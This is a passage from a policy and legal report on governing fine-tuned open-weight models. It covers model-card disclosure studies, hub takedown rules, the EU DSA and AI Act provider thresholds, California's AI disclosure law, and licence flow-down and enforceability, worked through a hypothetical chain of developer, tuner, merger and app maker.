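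*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on January 11, 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card.

The gap between 67% and 99.6% arises mainly because the studies cover different models. Laufer and colleagues counted nearly everything on the hub, including models that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues found that only 851,000 of 1.88 million models had at least 200 downloads. Many of the rest are probably experiments whose makers saw no reason to describe them. The 500 models in the later study are about one in 3,700 of those on the hub, and they have large audiences.

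Laufer and colleagues also report that missing cards are concentrated among models with no recorded relatives. This is probably partly because the `base_model` field is inside the card, so an uploader who writes no card has nowhere to name the parent model. A derivative without a card will therefore tend to look like a model without a parent, and the third of the hub's models that lack cards may include many derivatives that the trees omit.

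Readers can infer little about a card's contents from its existence. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields for 75.2% of the 500 models, but they searched for safety information using keywords from a list of AI risks by the US standards institute NIST. Information security came up for 288 models, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for 256, and harmful bias or homogenisation for 183. The last category comes closest to a model's values, but a standard warning that the model "may be biased" could be enough for it to be counted. Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections consist of broad disclaimers without a test or an observed failure.

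Only 21.2% of the 500 models came with an acceptable use policy. This figure leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, because their cards and licences don't mention the usage policy that Alibaba publishes elsewhere. Adding the Qwen models, 19.2% of the sample, would bring the share to about 40%. But leaving them out is reasonable if the question is whether someone who downloads a model would learn about the policy from its card and licence.

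For B's model, the most serious gap is what Chae and colleagues call hidden heritage. Developers rarely disclose in any standard form which other AI systems wrote a model's training data or judged its answers, so a downloader cannot tell whether the model's refusals or moral outlook came from one of those systems. Chae and colleagues propose a card template that would ask for this information. Popularity doesn't seem to help. Among the 500, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety and governance language the documentation contained, while the developer's identity mattered much more.

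Disclosure of training data has also declined. Longpre and colleagues report that models whose developers disclosed the available training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. Some of this decline reflects a change in what people download. Small models for classifying and searching text dominated in the earlier period, and their developers named their data more often. Whatever the cause, a tuner who starts from a popular model is now less likely to be able to find out what it was trained on.

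Laufer and colleagues compared the licence fields of 320,065 parent–child pairs and found that they differed in 15% of them, or about 48,000. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone passing the model on to include the agreement. Derivatives of models under that licence most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which lists forbidden uses.

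Laufer and colleagues suggest that a preference for openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness would also explain much of the pattern, since uploaders select the licence from a menu and Apache and MIT are the familiar choices. Either way, the licence listed on a derivative's page is the uploader's choice and may not match what the original developer allows. The next section covers audits that trace how licence terms get lost, and what the loss means legally.

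### What hubs forbid, and what they have removed

Hubs have content rules. Hugging Face's forbid unlawful material, malware, harassment, sexual content made without the consent of the people it depicts, and content that promotes hatred or violence. Visitors can report a page, and staff may then ask the uploader to change it, restrict access or take it down.

Uploaders have milder tools. They can add a "not-for-all-audiences" tag, which makes Hugging Face show a warning that visitors can click through to reach the card. They can also gate a model, which requires people to log in, share contact details and accept conditions before downloading the files. Some developers approve each request by hand, while others let the hub approve everyone automatically. If Lab A gates its model, it has a list of the people who downloaded it, including B. But the gate doesn't carry over to B's derivative, so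 unless B sets up its own, C can download B's model without Lab A knowing.

None of these rules restricts which side a model takes on a contested question, short of hatred or incitement. B's family-first model breaks no rule, and neither would a rival that told every teenager to ignore their parents. Hugging Face hosts both the DeepSeek model and R1 1776, Perplexity's attempt to remove that model's political refusals. This neutrality is easy to defend, because a hub that approved only acceptable views on marriage would have to choose those views for users in every country. A hub could still require uploaders to disclose that they had tuned a model to favour one side, because it wouldn't have to judge that side's merits.

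Among model removals, GPT-4chan's comes closest to a judgement about values. In 2022 the YouTuber and machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model, on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism, and used the result to post on the board. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads. The model expressed a stable outlook, and Kilcher had chosen data that would produce it. But the objection was to hate speech and abuse by bots, so the case gives little reason to think that Hugging Face would remove a model for expressing conventional or unconventional views on marriage.

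Hubs also remove some models because of whom they depict. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 such models to Hugging Face. A ban by one hub can therefore have little effect on what people can download.

Removal by the original uploader has the same weakness. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, and other users uploaded copies. In the download figures that Longpre and colleagues compiled for models created over the following year, a copy with the same name ranked second, with 2.4% of all downloads, and an archive copy had another 1.1%. Derivatives that named Runway's page as their base now had a broken link. If Hugging Face removed B's model, C's merge could likewise remain online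 with a broken link to its parent.

### What EU law requires of a host

Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, a host isn't liable for material that its users store if it doesn't know the material is illegal, or if it quickly removes or blocks the material once it knows. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what users upload. A hub stores weights and cards at the uploader's request, so it fits the definition of a host.

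The system for reporting illegal material to hosts is called notice and action. Article 16 requires hosts to give anyone an easy electronic way to report it. A proper notice explains why the material is illegal and gives its exact location. The notice counts as giving the host knowledge of the material only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. If the host then removes the material or restricts access, Article 17 normally requires it to tell the uploader why. Platforms above the size of a small business must also let the uploader challenge the decision.

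Suppose the pupil's school is in the EU and sends Hugging Face a notice about B's model, attaching the app's advice that defying one's parents should be a last resort. Hugging Face has to process the notice, but the DSA defines illegal content by reference to other EU and national laws, and no EU law prohibits a model from recommending deference to parents. Hugging Face may leave B's page up without losing its immunity. It may instead remove the page under its own terms, if they cover the case, and tell B why.

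Even when a model's outputs are clearly illegal, it may not be obvious that the model is. A file of weights contains no intimate image of anyone, although a user can produce one with it. The DSA's definition of illegal content includes information that breaks the law "in relation to an activity", which gives a complainant an argument against a model built to make such images. The EU's ban on systems that make intimate images without consent strengthens that argument. A general-purpose model that can be misused in the same way is a much harder case, because a hub employee would have to weigh its lawful uses, and a notice is supposed to make that sort of legal examination unnecessary.

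The AI Act adds few duties for a hub that merely stores other people's models. Article 2(5) preserves the DSA's liability rules for intermediaries. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository as the provider, rather than the repository. So Lab A keeps its duties when it uploads a model to Hugging Face. Separate thresholds determine whether Group B becomes a provider when it tunes Lab A's model.

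A hub can also tune models itself. Hugging Face's staff made Zephyr 7B Beta by tuning a model from the French company Mistral with DPO on UltraFeedback, and the company uses Zephyr as an example in its instructions for the `base_model` field. Although Hugging Face also hosts Zephyr, it cannot rely on a host's immunity for training that it did itself.

### California's disclosure rules

California has gone further than the EU in giving hubs a duty of their own, though for a different purpose. The California AI Transparency Act, enacted in 2024 as SB 942, aims to help people recognise AI-generated images, video and audio. It requires a "covered provider", a party that produces a generative AI system available to the public in the state, to put a hidden disclosure in such content. The disclosure gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier.

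A licensee may switch off the disclosure in a provider's system. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the version of the Act that took effect on August 2, 2026 required providers to make licensees agree by contract to keep the disclosure working. If a provider learned that a licensee had disabled it, the provider had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

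That rule fits a company with a few paying licensees better than it fits an open-weight release. The Apache 2.0 licence, for example, grants an irrevocable right to use and modify the work, so a developer who had released a model under it had no clear power to do what the statute required. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes this permanence as part of what makes open software useful, because the original developer can't withdraw permission from people who have already built on the software.

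The revocation rule lasted less than two months. SB 1000 replaced it on September 30, 2026, with immediate effect. Under the final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, when a provider grants a licence, it only has to tell the licensee about the licensee's obligations. If the provider later knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to either end that licensee's authorisation or send a notice. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using and distributing the system, including modified versions, and to report back. If the licensee fails to report, or reports having done neither, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General.

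Suppose Lab A also releases an image model, and B publishes a version without the hidden disclosure. If Lab A finds out on a Monday, it could send its notice as late as Thursday, and B would then have until the following Monday to fix or withdraw its version. Lab A doesn't have to look for such versions, because SB 1000 expressly does not require providers to monitor or investigate what licensees do. An earlier draft already contained this limit, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), but still made the licensee's obligations part of the licence terms.

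The new rule is close to the principle Slater defends, that duties should follow what a party knows and controls. It spares Lab A an impossible search through thousands of derivatives. But it also gives Lab A a reason not to examine any of them, since a developer that never does so will seldom learn anything that starts the 72-hour clock.

SB 1000 may also have made small tuners into covered providers. The earlier law applied only to systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users, but that threshold is gone, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The Act covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a publicly accessible system. If tuning counts as producing, a hobbyist who releases a modified image model would need to supply working disclosures and offer users a free tool for checking them, though a suitable third-party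 tool is enough.

The hub's own duty begins on January 1, 2027, under a 2025 amendment reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). The amendment defines a hosting platform as a website or app from which Californians can download the source code or weights of a generative AI system, whether or not they pay. A platform must not "knowingly make available" a system that doesn't place the required disclosures. SB 1000 left this provision unchanged but rewrote the disclosure section it refers to. By removing the user threshold, SB 1000 may have increased the number of models a hub must exclude.

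A hub will often have trouble telling whether a model complies. Image weights produce a picture, but separate software often writes the disclosure into the file, so the same weights may comply in one program and not in another. Because the ban applies only to what a hub does knowingly, Hugging Face probably doesn't have to test every upload, but it would be unwise to ignore a specific and credible report. The Act requires Lab A to notify B and, if necessary, the Attorney General, but not the hub.

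Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty. Each day counts as a new violation for covered providers, large online platforms, and makers of cameras and recorders. The sentence that sets this daily rule doesn't mention hosting platforms, so a hub could owe much less if a court reads the omission literally.

None of this applies to the model in the homework app. The Act's definition of a generative system includes one that produces text, but the disclosure duty covers only images, video and audio. The more sensible reading is that a hub may host a model if the law requires no disclosure from it, although the ban on hosting systems that don't place disclosures could, read in isolation, cover text models.

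Even for images, the required disclosure identifies only one provider and one system, not the system's parent models or who tuned them. If C merged two image models and fully complied with the Act, a picture from the merged model could carry C's name without any mention of A or B.

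## What do licences demand of people who re-tune a model?

For a text model such as Lab A's, the rules that should carry over from A to D are in A's licence, which sets the conditions for using, changing and passing on the weights. The school could start with the licence if it obliged B to disclose its preference data or ruled out certain values, but none of the common licences does either.

### Four families of licence

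Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive licences written for ordinary software. They let anyone use, change and sell the work, as long as they keep certain notices when they pass it on. These two licences cover 286 of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined. The other three licence families add a list of forbidden uses. Meta's community licence covers its Llama models, and Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* cover the versions before Gemma 4. The OpenRAIL family ("RAIL" stands for responsible AI licence) includes CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the licence of the image model Stable Diffusion.

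| | Apache 2.0 and MIT | Llama community licence | Gemma Terms of Use | OpenRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is a derivative? | Apache: a modified version that is itself an original work of authorship. MIT: no definition | "Derivative works" of Meta's materials | A modified model, a work based on Gemma, or a model trained on its output to perform like it | Much the same as Gemma's |
| Notice of changes | Apache: a notice in changed files. MIT: none | "Llama" at the start of the model's name, and an attribution file | A notice in changed files | A notice in changed files |
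| Do use restrictions flow down? | There are none | Yes, with a copy of the agreement | Yes, as an enforceable term in the next agreement | Yes, as an enforceable term in the next agreement |
| Who can end permission? | No general right to do so; Apache's patent licence ends for users who sue over patents | Meta, for a breach | Google, for a breach; the user must then delete all copies | The licensor may restrict use that breaks the licence |
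| Who disclaims liability? | The developer and other contributors | Meta | Google | The licensor |

Section 4 of the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache 2.0 License* requires "prominent notices stating that You changed the files". The line "Group B modified this file" is enough, and B needn't explain what it changed or why.

A flow-down clause obliges anyone who passes on a model to impose the same restrictions on the next recipient. Meta's Llama 2 licence (copy in the AboutCode licence catalogue) requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to supply the agreement too. Google goes further by requiring the distributor to write the restrictions into its own agreement with the recipient and draw attention to them.

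Meta's naming rule is broader than the others because the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* also applies it to anyone who uses a Llama model's outputs to train or improve another model and then distributes the result. The Llama 3.2 licence had the same rule. If B's judge was a Llama model and Lab A's model was not, the name of B's model should still begin with "Llama", because the judge's verdicts are outputs and B used them to improve a model. This is the only clause in the four families' licences that might reveal which company's model judged B's pairs. Google's definition of a derivative also covers training on outputs, but only when the purpose is to make the new model perform similarly to Gemma, and verdicts in favour of family duty hardly serve that purpose.

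### Forbidden uses and permitted values

Chae and colleagues compared the use policies for Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion. All five forbid uses that infringe rights or cause harm, break the law, or deceive people. Some add further bans, such as DeepSeek's on military uses and Gemma's on sexually explicit ones. These rules govern what people do with a model. Neither B's instruction to favour family duty nor the opposite instruction would break any of them.

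The bans on discrimination in the DeepSeek and Stable Diffusion terms come closer. If B's model told daughters to obey their parents and sons to do as they like, D might break such a ban by using the model to advise pupils. It would be harder to show that B broke it by training the model, since B may never have advised anyone.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) quotes another relevant clause, from the Llama 3.2 policy, which forbids any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Someone who trains a Llama model to stop refusing dangerous requests probably breaks this rule. If Lab A had a similar rule and had trained its model to stay neutral about marriage, A could argue that B removed a safety measure. That argument would be weak, because neutrality about marriage is not obviously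 a safety measure. The clause also protects only what the developer built in, so it would not cover values that Lab A's model never had a safeguard against.

Henderson and Lemley also quote the licence for Stable Diffusion 2, which forbids using the model to exploit a group's vulnerability, such as its members' age, to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. If Lab A's licence had the same clause, the pupil's lawyers could point to her age, but they would still have to prove exploitation and likely harm. Showing that the app gave advice her school dislikes would not be nearly enough.

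There is a respectable reason for licences to leave values out. Chae and colleagues cite an argument that developers can justify restricting conduct only if the rules are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is illegitimate. There is no such agreement on contested questions. But this doesn't justify leaving out disclosure, in licences or in the hubs' rules. A licence could require B to describe the instruction it gave the judge.

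### The chain under two licences

Suppose Lab A licenses its model on terms copied from Google's earlier Gemma terms. B's tuned model is then a derivative, so when B uploads it, B must put A's use restrictions into its own licence, tell downloaders about them, supply a copy of A's agreement, add a notice file and mark the files it changed. B may add terms that don't conflict with A's. C has the same duties for its merge, even if it has never visited A's page, because the terms cover the model "regardless of the source that you obtained it from".

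D has similar duties, because Google counts offering a model's functionality over the web as distribution. D must include A's restrictions in its contract with the school, and probably has to hand over A's agreement too. The school would therefore learn that the app is built on Lab A's model. But it might never hear of B, because no clause requires C or D to pass on B's name.

If D broke a restriction, A could end D's permission and require D to delete every copy of the model and its derivatives. The marriage advice breaks no restriction, so it gives A no such power. A's terms also disclaim liability to everyone who accepts them and make users "solely responsible" for what the model writes. If B and C use similar wording, each party disclaims liability to the next, and only D has a contract with the school.

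Under Apache 2.0, B and C would each have to supply the licence, mark the files they changed and keep A's copyright notices. They would have no use restrictions to pass on. If D's app runs the model on D's server, D distributes no copies and owes the school no notice. If the app installs the model on pupils' tablets, D must include the licence and the notices. D may then offer schools a warranty, but only on its own behalf, and it must protect A and the other contributors from any claims that result. Nothing the app tells a pupil would allow A to withdraw its permission.

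B could comply fully with either licence without disclosing a single preference pair, the name of its judge or the instruction it gave.

### Google loosens its terms and Meta keeps them

On April 2, 2026, Google moved from the stricter of these two arrangements to the looser one. It announced in *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on its open-source blog, that Gemma 4 was the first version under Apache 2.0. It gave autonomy, control and clarity as its reasons, and wrote that developers could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". By then, people had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants. Earlier versions stay under the old terms.

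With Gemma 4, Google gave up the right to forbid particular uses through the licence, to make tuners pass those restrictions on, and to withdraw permission from users who misused the model and demand that they delete derivatives. It also gave up its claim over models that others train on Gemma's output. The old terms reserved a right to restrict usage "remotely or otherwise", but Google has no obvious way to disable a file on somebody else's computer, and it could not plausibly have inspected 100,000 variants. Google therefore mostly lost the ability to threaten legal action, along with a public statement of what it considered misuse.

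Laufer and colleagues found that some tuners were already relabelling Gemma derivatives as Apache 2.0 or MIT before the change. The Apache label is now correct for derivatives of Gemma 4.

Meta has kept its restrictions on Llama. On its developer site, Meta lets people fine-tune Llama models for additional languages if they comply with the community licence and the acceptable use policy.

Alibaba has tried to combine the two approaches by releasing most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and publishing a separate usage policy. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence often overrides such a policy, because Apache grants broad rights with no conditions on use and lists every condition for redistribution. A developer who wants use restrictions has to put them in the licence. The result is no longer open source in the usual sense, because the Open Source Initiative, which approves open source licences,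 doesn't allow them to exclude any field of activity.

### Could Lab A enforce its licence?

The American legal scholars Henderson and Lemley doubt that most of these terms would hold up in court. Their argument begins with copyright, which normally makes it unlawful to copy someone's work without permission. A developer can therefore grant permission on conditions, and a person who ignores the conditions loses the permission. But if nobody owns a copyright in the weights, C never needed A's permission, so A can't enforce the conditions by withdrawing it.

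American copyright protects only what a human author creates. The US Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. The user asks for a poem, but the machine generates the wording. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training. Developers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the model's weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights arguably fall into that category because they turn an input into an output.

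Copyright protects compiled programs, which are also long strings of numbers. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because a compiler translates code that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. Copyright probably also protects the software that runs the model, they say, but users can easily replace it.

The same reasoning applies to B. Henderson and Lemley discuss models that researchers have trained to take particular political viewpoints, and conclude that choosing the data is no closer to authorship than writing a prompt. On that view, B would own no copyright in the tuned weights, even though its 60,000 pairs may determine what the model says about marriage. The reasoning would also affect Apache 2.0, which defines both the original and the derivative as works of authorship. If weights are not works of authorship, even the modest duty to keep A's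 notices has no basis in copyright.

That leaves contract law. US courts treat online terms as contracts, as Newman and Sawicki note in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026), which found such terms on all 86 AI tools in its sample. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. Courts generally enforce agreements that people must click to accept, as they must when downloading Llama from Meta's official repository, but are much more sceptical of terms that are only linked from a page. If B clicked "accept" on Lab A's page and then uploaded its derivative without the terms, A may have a claim against B, but C and D never agreed to anything. Even against B, A would struggle to put a figure on its loss, and B may be unable to pay.

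Even a valid contract can be unenforceable in the United States, because federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", some state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about how far preemption extends to contracts. The federal appeals court in New York has applied it broadly, while the one in Chicago has largely refused to. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the hardest to enforce, since they come closest to giving the developer an exclusive right over copying. Bans on deception or malicious code are more likely to be enforceable, because they protect people from harm and have less to do with copying.

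Finally, developers have shown little interest in testing their terms in court. According to Henderson and Lemley, by 2025 developers had suspended some accounts on their own services, but none had sought damages or a court order against someone who broke the terms. They had plenty of opportunities. Almost all Stable Diffusion licences forbid sexual images of people who haven't consented, and users made such images anyway. The San Francisco City Attorney, not a developer, sued websites that misused open models in this way.

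In 2026, Chae and colleagues reported that no precedent had settled whether copyright covers model weights, though they too thought protection unlikely. This uncertainty also weakened California's original licence-revocation rule, which relied on the kind of licence term that Henderson and Lemley doubt a court would enforce.

### Replies, and a revised Apache licence

Courts have enforced open-source licences before. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) cites the American case *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, which treated a licence's conditions as enforceable copyright conditions, and a French appeal court that awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange in 2024. Both cases concerned software that people had written, so they help Lab A only if a court decides that weights resemble code, which Henderson and Lemley dispute.

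Henderson and Lemley concede that some terms may bind a user who actually agreed to them, especially where courts are reluctant to apply preemption. They also expect companies to obey doubtful terms to avoid a lawsuit they would probably win. D has customers and a reputation, while B may have neither, so restrictions that B ignores may still influence D, provided they reach D at all.

Chae and colleagues rely less on courts. They suggest that hubs should make people acknowledge safety information before downloading, let users report violations, reward well-documented models with badges and visibility, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. The acknowledgement would also help with the contract problem, since C would have to agree to something before getting the weights. The other measures depend on the hub being willing to police uses it cannot see.

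A draft revision of Apache 2.0 for open-weight models defines a derivative as any model based on the original and modified by means such as fine-tuning, adaptation or merging. It drops the requirement that the result be an original work of authorship, and it covers "intellectual property or other rights" instead of copyright alone. Anyone who passes on a derivative must state in its model card that they changed the model. The licence also includes a use policy, borrowed from Meta's Llama 4, and the developer may end a user's permission for a material breach of that policy.

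This would remove the conflict between Apache's unconditional permission and a separate policy, and it would leave no doubt that B's tuned model and C's merge are derivatives. It would not solve the deeper problem that a licence can grant only rights the developer has. Calling them "other rights" doesn't create any. The draft also seems to have put an exemption in the wrong section by mistake. Meta's licence exempts people who receive a model inside a finished product from a section with special terms for very large companies. The draft copies this exemption into the section that grants permission to use the model, so those people would lose that permission if the draft were read literally.

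The draft changes little on values. B would have to disclose in B's card that B changed the model, but wouldn't have to describe the preference data. Users would have to acknowledge that the model may produce "biased, or objectionable content", which protects the developer but doesn't identify the bias.

### How often licence terms survive

Whether D has agreed to A's restrictions depends partly on whether D sees them. A research group at Queen's University in Canada has published three audits tracing licences from Hugging Face to software projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

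The earliest of these studies, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), collected information on 1.6 million models and selected the 9,112 with more than 20 likes. The researchers searched GitHub for Python code that mentioned these models and analysed the code's structure to confirm that it loaded them. They then used a licence scanner to identify the licences in each project, and checked whether these were compatible with the model's licence. For this check, they took rules from an existing table of compatible software licences and extended them to cover the use restrictions in AI licences.

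Of 362,424 links between a model and an application with known licences, 128,568 (35.5%) had conflicting licences. In 84.9% of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's or OpenRAIL, and the application had a permissive one. The result depends heavily on the rules used to judge compatibility. Under a European Commission table designed for ordinary software, only 3.2% of the links had conflicts. Jewitt and colleagues explain that the table omits the duty, common in AI licences, to include the original terms with an application.

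Their own table is better suited to the question, but 35.5% probably overestimates actual breaches. A GitHub project may contain only code that fetches the model from Hugging Face when someone runs it. The project's MIT licence then covers the code, and the project hasn't redistributed any weights. The figure is still a useful measure of lost information, because someone like D who looks only at the project's licence would see no sign of the model's restrictions.

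In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) examined licences in 232,270 chains, each running from a training dataset to a model to an application. They sorted the licences into seven categories, and in 87,639 chains all three items had a classifiable licence. AI-specific licences were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application, while permissive licences carried through from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has an AI-specific licence, but of the 321 applications that used it and had a known licence, 314 had a licence from a different category.

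The 2025 audit found an even lower survival rate at the same step, 0.4%. The newer sample includes only models that declare their training data, about 7.1% of those on Hugging Face, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't show an improvement. Both audits also over-represent popular models, and both compare licence labels without checking whether the full restrictions appear elsewhere in a project. Jewitt and colleagues advise developers who need their restrictions respected to use separate contracts or gated downloads rather than rely on the label. Either would give Lab A a record of B's agreement but wouldn't bind C.

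In *Permissive-Washing*, Jewitt and colleagues examine whether people meet even the undemanding conditions of the MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD-3-Clause licences. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* comes with instructions to include a copy of the licence, typically in a file called LICENSE. Jewitt and colleagues searched for the licence text and a copyright notice in 4,077 models with one of these three labels. The full text was missing from 95.8% of them, and only 3.2% had both the text and a notice. Of 16,408 applications with the same labels, 74.2% had both. Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations, seven met both conditions. Anthropic's preference dataset HH-RLHF, which Bhatia and colleagues used, also has an MIT label without the full text.

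The researchers think this could leave downstream users without a valid licence, but that seems too pessimistic when a developer releases its own model. If Lab A labels its model "Apache 2.0", everyone can find the standard text, and a court would probably treat the label as good evidence that A gave permission. The missing notices are a bigger problem for attribution, because downstream users can't preserve notices they never received.

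But attribution usually disappears even when the original developer supplies complete licence files. Jewitt and colleagues examined 2,104 links from such models to applications that used them, and found the model's copyright notice in 121, or 5.75%. Copying a notice takes a few seconds. A licence clause that required B to document 60,000 preference pairs, and C and D to pass the document on, would require much more of people who mostly don't keep the notice.

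## When does the EU AI Act make the tuner responsible?

A licence binds at most the people who have accepted it, but a statute applies to C and D even if they have never seen Lab A's terms. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers anyone who places an AI model or system on the EU market, including companies outside the EU. For general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, the Act puts the duties on the provider. B therefore has duties for its 60,000 pairs only if tuning Lab A's model made it a provider.

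### What a model's provider has to do

The European Commission, which enforces these rules, lists a provider's duties in its FAQ. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it built, trained and tested the model, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must give a second set of documents to companies that build the model into their own products. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

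None of these duties concerns what a model favours, so a provider can meet them all even if its model tells every teenager to obey their parents. But the documents for other companies must cover where the training data came from and how the provider selected it. If B owed D such documents, D would learn far more from them than from a typical model card.

Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

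A lower line, for counting as a general-purpose model at all, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, will usually qualify if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base enforcement on them. For many language models, they offer a simple estimate:

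training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Training Lab A's model took 6 × 8×10⁹ × 15×10¹² = 7.2×10²³ FLOP, about seven times the lower threshold and a fourteenth of the upper one. Lab A is therefore the provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk. If it released the model before August 2, 2025, it has until August 2, 2027 to comply.

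### The one-third rule

The Act mentions that people may fine-tune models "into new models" but, as the law firm Freshfields points out, doesn't specify when that happens. The Commission drew on its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. It concluded that someone who modifies another party's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than one-third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change.

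If a tuner doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for one without. Lab A has published its parameter and token counts, so B can estimate the training compute. Had A kept the token count secret, B's threshold might have dropped from 2.4×10²³ to about 3.3×10²² FLOP. A developer that withholds such information can therefore cause its tuners to become providers after using less compute.

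According to the Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission's April 2025 draft set a fixed threshold, under which anyone who used more than about 3×10²¹ FLOP to modify a general-purpose model would be presumed to become a provider. In the final version, the Commission argued that training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model, so a relative threshold treats tuners of large and small models alike. That accounts for size but not for how long the original developer trained the model. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, a tuner reaches the threshold after training on about 0.67 trillion tokens. For Lab A's model, which is the same size, the threshold is 5 trillion tokens, although the same 60,000 pairs might change both models about equally.

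The Commission words the test more rigidly in its answers to frequently asked questions, where tuners become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than one-third of the original compute. Under the guidelines, a change that used little compute could still make someone a provider if its effect were large enough. The guidelines deserve more weight because the Commission intends to base enforcement on them. Still, a tuner who had read only the shorter answer would reasonably conclude that only compute matters.

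### B's run against the line

To estimate B's compute, assume that each answer and its prompt total 500 tokens, that B goes through the 60,000 pairs once, and that training updates all 8 billion weights. Running the reference model adds about two operations per weight for each token.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's training | 6 × 8×10⁹ × 15×10¹² | 7.2×10²³ |
| One-third of that | 7.2×10²³ ÷ 3 | 2.4×10²³ |
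| B's training | 6 × 8×10⁹ × 60×10⁶ | 2.9×10¹⁸ |
| B's reference model | 2 × 8×10⁹ × 60×10⁶ | 1.0×10¹⁸ |
| B's total | | about 4×10¹⁸ |

B's run used about 60,000 times less compute than the threshold, and about 800 times less than the threshold in the April draft. Different assumptions would hardly affect the conclusion. Three passes through the data would still leave B 20,000 times below the threshold, and using an adapter would reduce the compute. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights, so B need not count what its AI judge used. Even if B had to include a judge with 70 billion parameters, the run would still be about 20,000 times below the threshold.

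B would need 3.75 billion pairs to reach the threshold. At the $33 to $53 per run estimated earlier, that would cost between $2 million and $3.3 million, not including the cost of writing and judging the answers. C is even further below the threshold. Averaging two models takes about three operations per parameter, or 2.4×10¹⁰ in total, which is one ten-trillionth of the threshold.

Perplexity's R1 1776 would also fall short of a third of the original training compute. If each of its 40,000 training examples ran to 5,000 tokens, the total would be 200 million. The parameter counts cancel out when a tuner updates the whole model, so 200 million tokens would exceed the one-third threshold only if DeepSeek had used fewer than 600 million. Lab A's much smaller model was trained on 25,000 times as many.

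Despite these numbers, B could still become a provider under the guidelines, but only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. B's model still performs the same range of tasks, so its generality hasn't changed. Advising deference to parents instead of independence isn't a new capability. Systemic risk, as the Act defines it, arises only from the capabilities of the most advanced models, and an 8-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to be one of them. B can therefore reverse a model's values on marriage without becoming its provider, and this would be true even if all three properties were measured perfectly.

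B may have a second defence. Placing a model on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free. If B really is three pseudonymous volunteers with nothing to sell, it might not be a provider, however much compute it used.

### Who documents a small change?

A tuner above the threshold doesn't take over all of Lab A's duties. Its technical documents need to cover only the modification, including the new training data, and its copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the data it added. These limits don't apply to models with systemic risk. Anyone who becomes the provider of a modified version of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

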